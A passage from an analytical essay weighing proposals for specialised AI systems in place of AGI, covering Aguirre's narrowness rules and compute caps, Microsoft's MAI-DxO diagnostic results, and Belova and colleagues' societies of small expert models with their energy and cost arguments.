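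Aguirre's plan differs from an agreement to slow down. When Hassabis and Amodei indicated in January 2026 that they would rather stop if their rivals stopped too, they were talking about the pace of development. A company could honour such an agreement without building anything narrower, and could keep selling its existing general-purpose models.

Slower AGI development might still help specialised systems for a while. Suppose one costs $20 million to build and earns $12 million a year until a general-purpose model overtakes it. The developer loses $8 million if that happens after one year, but makes $4 million if a slowdown delays it until the end of the second. The motive to build AGI would remain, though, because companies would expect to resume the work later.

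### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft's proposal relies on the company's own restraint. On 6 November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now heads Microsoft's AI division, announced a new research team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes extremely capable systems that focus on particular problems, tend to work in one field, and have limited autonomy. He hopes they will bring "almost all the benefits of AI" without the most extreme risks.

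Suleyman writes that a superintelligence able to learn anything would be more valuable than anything people have ever known, and he does not claim that other companies will lose interest in it. He also admits that companies building less safe versions may be able to move faster. He thinks solving this problem will take coordination among companies and governments, but he proposes no particular law.

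The programme's timing suggests that Microsoft wanted more generality than it had. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had barred it from doing its own AGI research and limited the size of the models it could train. Suleyman announced his team nine days after the October 2025 agreement that lifted the ban. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) treats the move as an attempt to catch up in the race to AGI. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) also describes Microsoft as joining a race, but one in which the company says it will put human control ahead of maximum capability. One of the three uses Suleyman describes, an AI companion that helps people learn, work and feel supported, is hardly narrow.

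His best example of a specialised system is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which language models play a panel of doctors. One questions the patient, another orders tests, and a third challenges the others' conclusions before the panel agrees on a diagnosis.

Microsoft's researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the doctor or AI starts with a short summary and has to request everything else. A separate model holds the full record and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. The test counts the cost of visits and procedures as well as correct diagnoses, so ordering every possible scan is a poor strategy.

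In the first results, from 2025, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85 percent of cases correctly and doctors about 20 percent. But the doctors had to work without textbooks, colleagues or AI tools, according to Medical Economics, so the comparison doesn't measure how well they would diagnose difficult cases with that help.

A study published in *Science* in October 2026 was fairer, because doctors could use reference works. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2 percent of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36.1 percent for general physicians. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 percent. Both tests were simulations. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, the comparison also left out the specialists and medical teams who usually handle such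 difficult cases.

Most of the system's advantage came from the general-purpose models inside it. The table shows the share of the journal cases that three models diagnosed correctly, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

| Model | By itself | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |

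GPT-5 with a short, plain prompt was already 42.8 percentage points ahead of the doctors, and MAI-DxO added only about four more. MAI-DxO helped more with cost, cutting the estimate per case from $8,400 to about $5,400. On emergency cases, it barely changed accuracy or cost. On the journal cases, it improved GPT-5.5 much more than GPT-5, partly because GPT-5.5 did worse alone, so a specialised layer can still be worth adding to a recent model. But a hospital that used the best version of MAI-DxO would bring business to OpenAI, which is trying to build AGI.

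MAI-DxO was still some way from ordinary medical use in October 2026. Microsoft was planning an evaluation at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, where consenting patients would use the system alongside their normal care. It was also working with the Mayo Clinic on a foundation model for health, due in 2027. That model may be more specialised than MAI-DxO, which gets its medical knowledge from other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026), Suleyman wants the medical work to give Microsoft an advantage over laboratories that concentrate on general models.

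Microsoft is paying for the research and could plausibly earn the money back, because it already sells dictation and radiology software to hospitals. Little except its own promises would keep it from building a more general system.

### Societies of small models

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to claiming that specialised systems would remove the reason to build AGI. It proposes "societies" of small language models, each an expert in one field. A small general-purpose model would split up a request and send each part to the right expert. For example, a question about a new drug might go partly to a model trained in biochemistry and partly to one trained in law.

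Each expert would learn from a knowledge graph, a map of the facts in its field and how they relate. Suppose the graph records that a drug acts on a certain protein and that this protein is overactive in a disease. A program can follow the two links, write a question about whether the drug might treat the disease, and supply the reasoning step by step. Belova and colleagues think that training on many such examples would teach a small model to reason in its field, whereas ordinary text would mainly teach it facts and vocabulary.

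Their main argument is about energy. A developer trains a model once but uses energy every time somebody runs it, and the two amounts become equal after

*t* = *E* / (*N* × *e*)

days, where *E* is the energy used in training, *N* is the number of requests a day and *e* is the energy each request takes. If training takes 50 gigawatt-hours and the model answers a billion requests a day at half a watt-hour each, running it has used as much energy as training it after only 100 days. For a popular model, the energy per request soon matters more than the energy spent on training, and small models need much less per request.

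The paper's figures do not show how much energy specialisation would save. Belova and colleagues report that a small model on a laptop answers a short prompt with less than 0.001 watt-hours, while the general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1 uses about 29 watt-hours on a very long request, but they warn that the two jobs are too different to compare. On the same long request, GPT-4o used only about 3 watt-hours, and DeepSeek-R1 used about 7 when it ran on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the saving therefore seems achievable by choosing another general-purpose model or running the same one elsewhere.

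The evidence on price has a similar problem, because it compares two general-purpose models. Belova and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.6 costs $25 per million output tokens, 11.4 times DeepSeek-R1's launch price. That gap shows that general-purpose models can be cheap.

Belova and colleagues also propose choosing the model with the highest ratio of performance in its field to energy and cost. Taken literally, this rule would select a model that is right 60 percent of the time over one that is right 95 percent of the time at twice the cost, though a hospital would probably choose the second. Elsewhere they ask for expert-level performance within a budget. This is more sensible, but it requires a minimum standard that their formula leaves out.

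In this plan, universities, professional associations and businesses would pay for the models they needed, and the rising cost of giant models, rather than any law, would discourage other developers from building them. Belova and colleagues write that if a society of experts outperformed the giant models in every field, a single general model would no longer be "the necessary endpoint of AI research". Like Drexler's conclusion about comprehensive services, that is almost true by definition, and the difficult part is building a society of experts that performs that well.

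Cheaper AI might not reduce total spending. They accept that using a resource more efficiently can increase demand so much that total use rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox, so they think efficiency must be combined with deliberate limits or a carbon price. They have also applied for patents on some of the methods they recommend, which gives them a financial interest in the outcome.

### Specialists made from generalists

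The most serious difficulty for all these proposals is that the best specialised products are often adapted general-purpose models. MAI-DxO runs on GPT-5, and Belova and colleagues suggest starting from general-purpose models such as Phi and Llama to save energy. Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation also allows for a general system that specialises internally. A law that banned general models would therefore take away the models that many specialised ones are built from. If the law allowed them, companies would still have most of what they need to develop more general AI.

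It is also hard to say which adapted models are narrow. Aguirre's rules define a narrow system as one specifically designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. Suppose a company adapts a general-purpose model to review contracts and blocks all other requests. A regulator could classify the product as narrow, but the underlying model could still write software or plan a journey if somebody removed the block. Judging only the product would let a developer sell almost any general system as a set of narrow ones, while judging the underlying model would stop many ordinary business products from counting as narrow. Aguirre's rule for "passive" systems deals with this problem by taking into account what a system could do after modest changes, but his rule for narrow systems does not.

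His examples show the same uncertainty. He classes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games without being told the rules, as strongly general. That is reasonable for the learning method, but less so for a trained network that can play only chess.

Aguirre accepts that people will never all agree on whether a system is AGI, but he has two good replies. First, the developer would have to prove that a system is narrow, weak or passive, so doubtful cases would be decided against the company that wanted to sell the system. Second, his caps on computing power do not depend on any definition of generality. The computing power counted for an adapted model includes what was used to train the original, and the count for a small model trained on a larger one's output includes the larger one's training.

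Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses another 10²³ to adapt it for contracts. Both count towards the contract model's total, which is slightly more than 3 × 10²⁶. That is within the cap but above the limit for the small-system exemption, which could be no higher than 10²⁶, so the company would need to qualify for another exemption, such as the one for narrow systems. A company could not get around the cap by training a far larger model in private and selling only small specialised models made from it.

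The caps would become less effective as developers learned to do more with less computing power. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need a tenth as many in about two and a half years. Regulators could lower the cap, as he proposes, but a lower cap would also cover more of the general-purpose models behind specialised products. He admits that computing power might eventually become a poor guide to what a system can do, and that regulators would then have to assess risks and abilities directly.

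They would find that harder now than when he wrote. By late 2026, companies were selling agents that operated websites with little supervision, and some of the general-purpose models behind such agents could solve Olympiad mathematics problems. A regulator applying Aguirre's test might reasonably find all three properties in products that customers were already using, and would then have to decide whether to withdraw those products.
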